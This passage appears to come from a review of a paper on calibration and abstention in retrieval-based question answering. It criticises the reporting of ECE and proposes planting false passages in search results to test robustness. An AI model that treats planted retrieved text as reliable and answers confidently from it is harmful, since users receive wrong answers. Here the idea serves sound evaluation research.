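They report ECE only before and after the full training, so the effect of the confidence term on calibration is unknown. Removing that term lowered attempted accuracy by about one point for each model.

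None of the three question sets is adversarial, and the passages came from an ordinary search. A false passage could make a model assign a high probability to a wrong answer, and training on reliable passages may not prepare it for that. Researchers could test this by planting false passages among the search results, as *The Synthetic Web* did, and checking whether the model abstains more often or becomes less confident on the affected questions.
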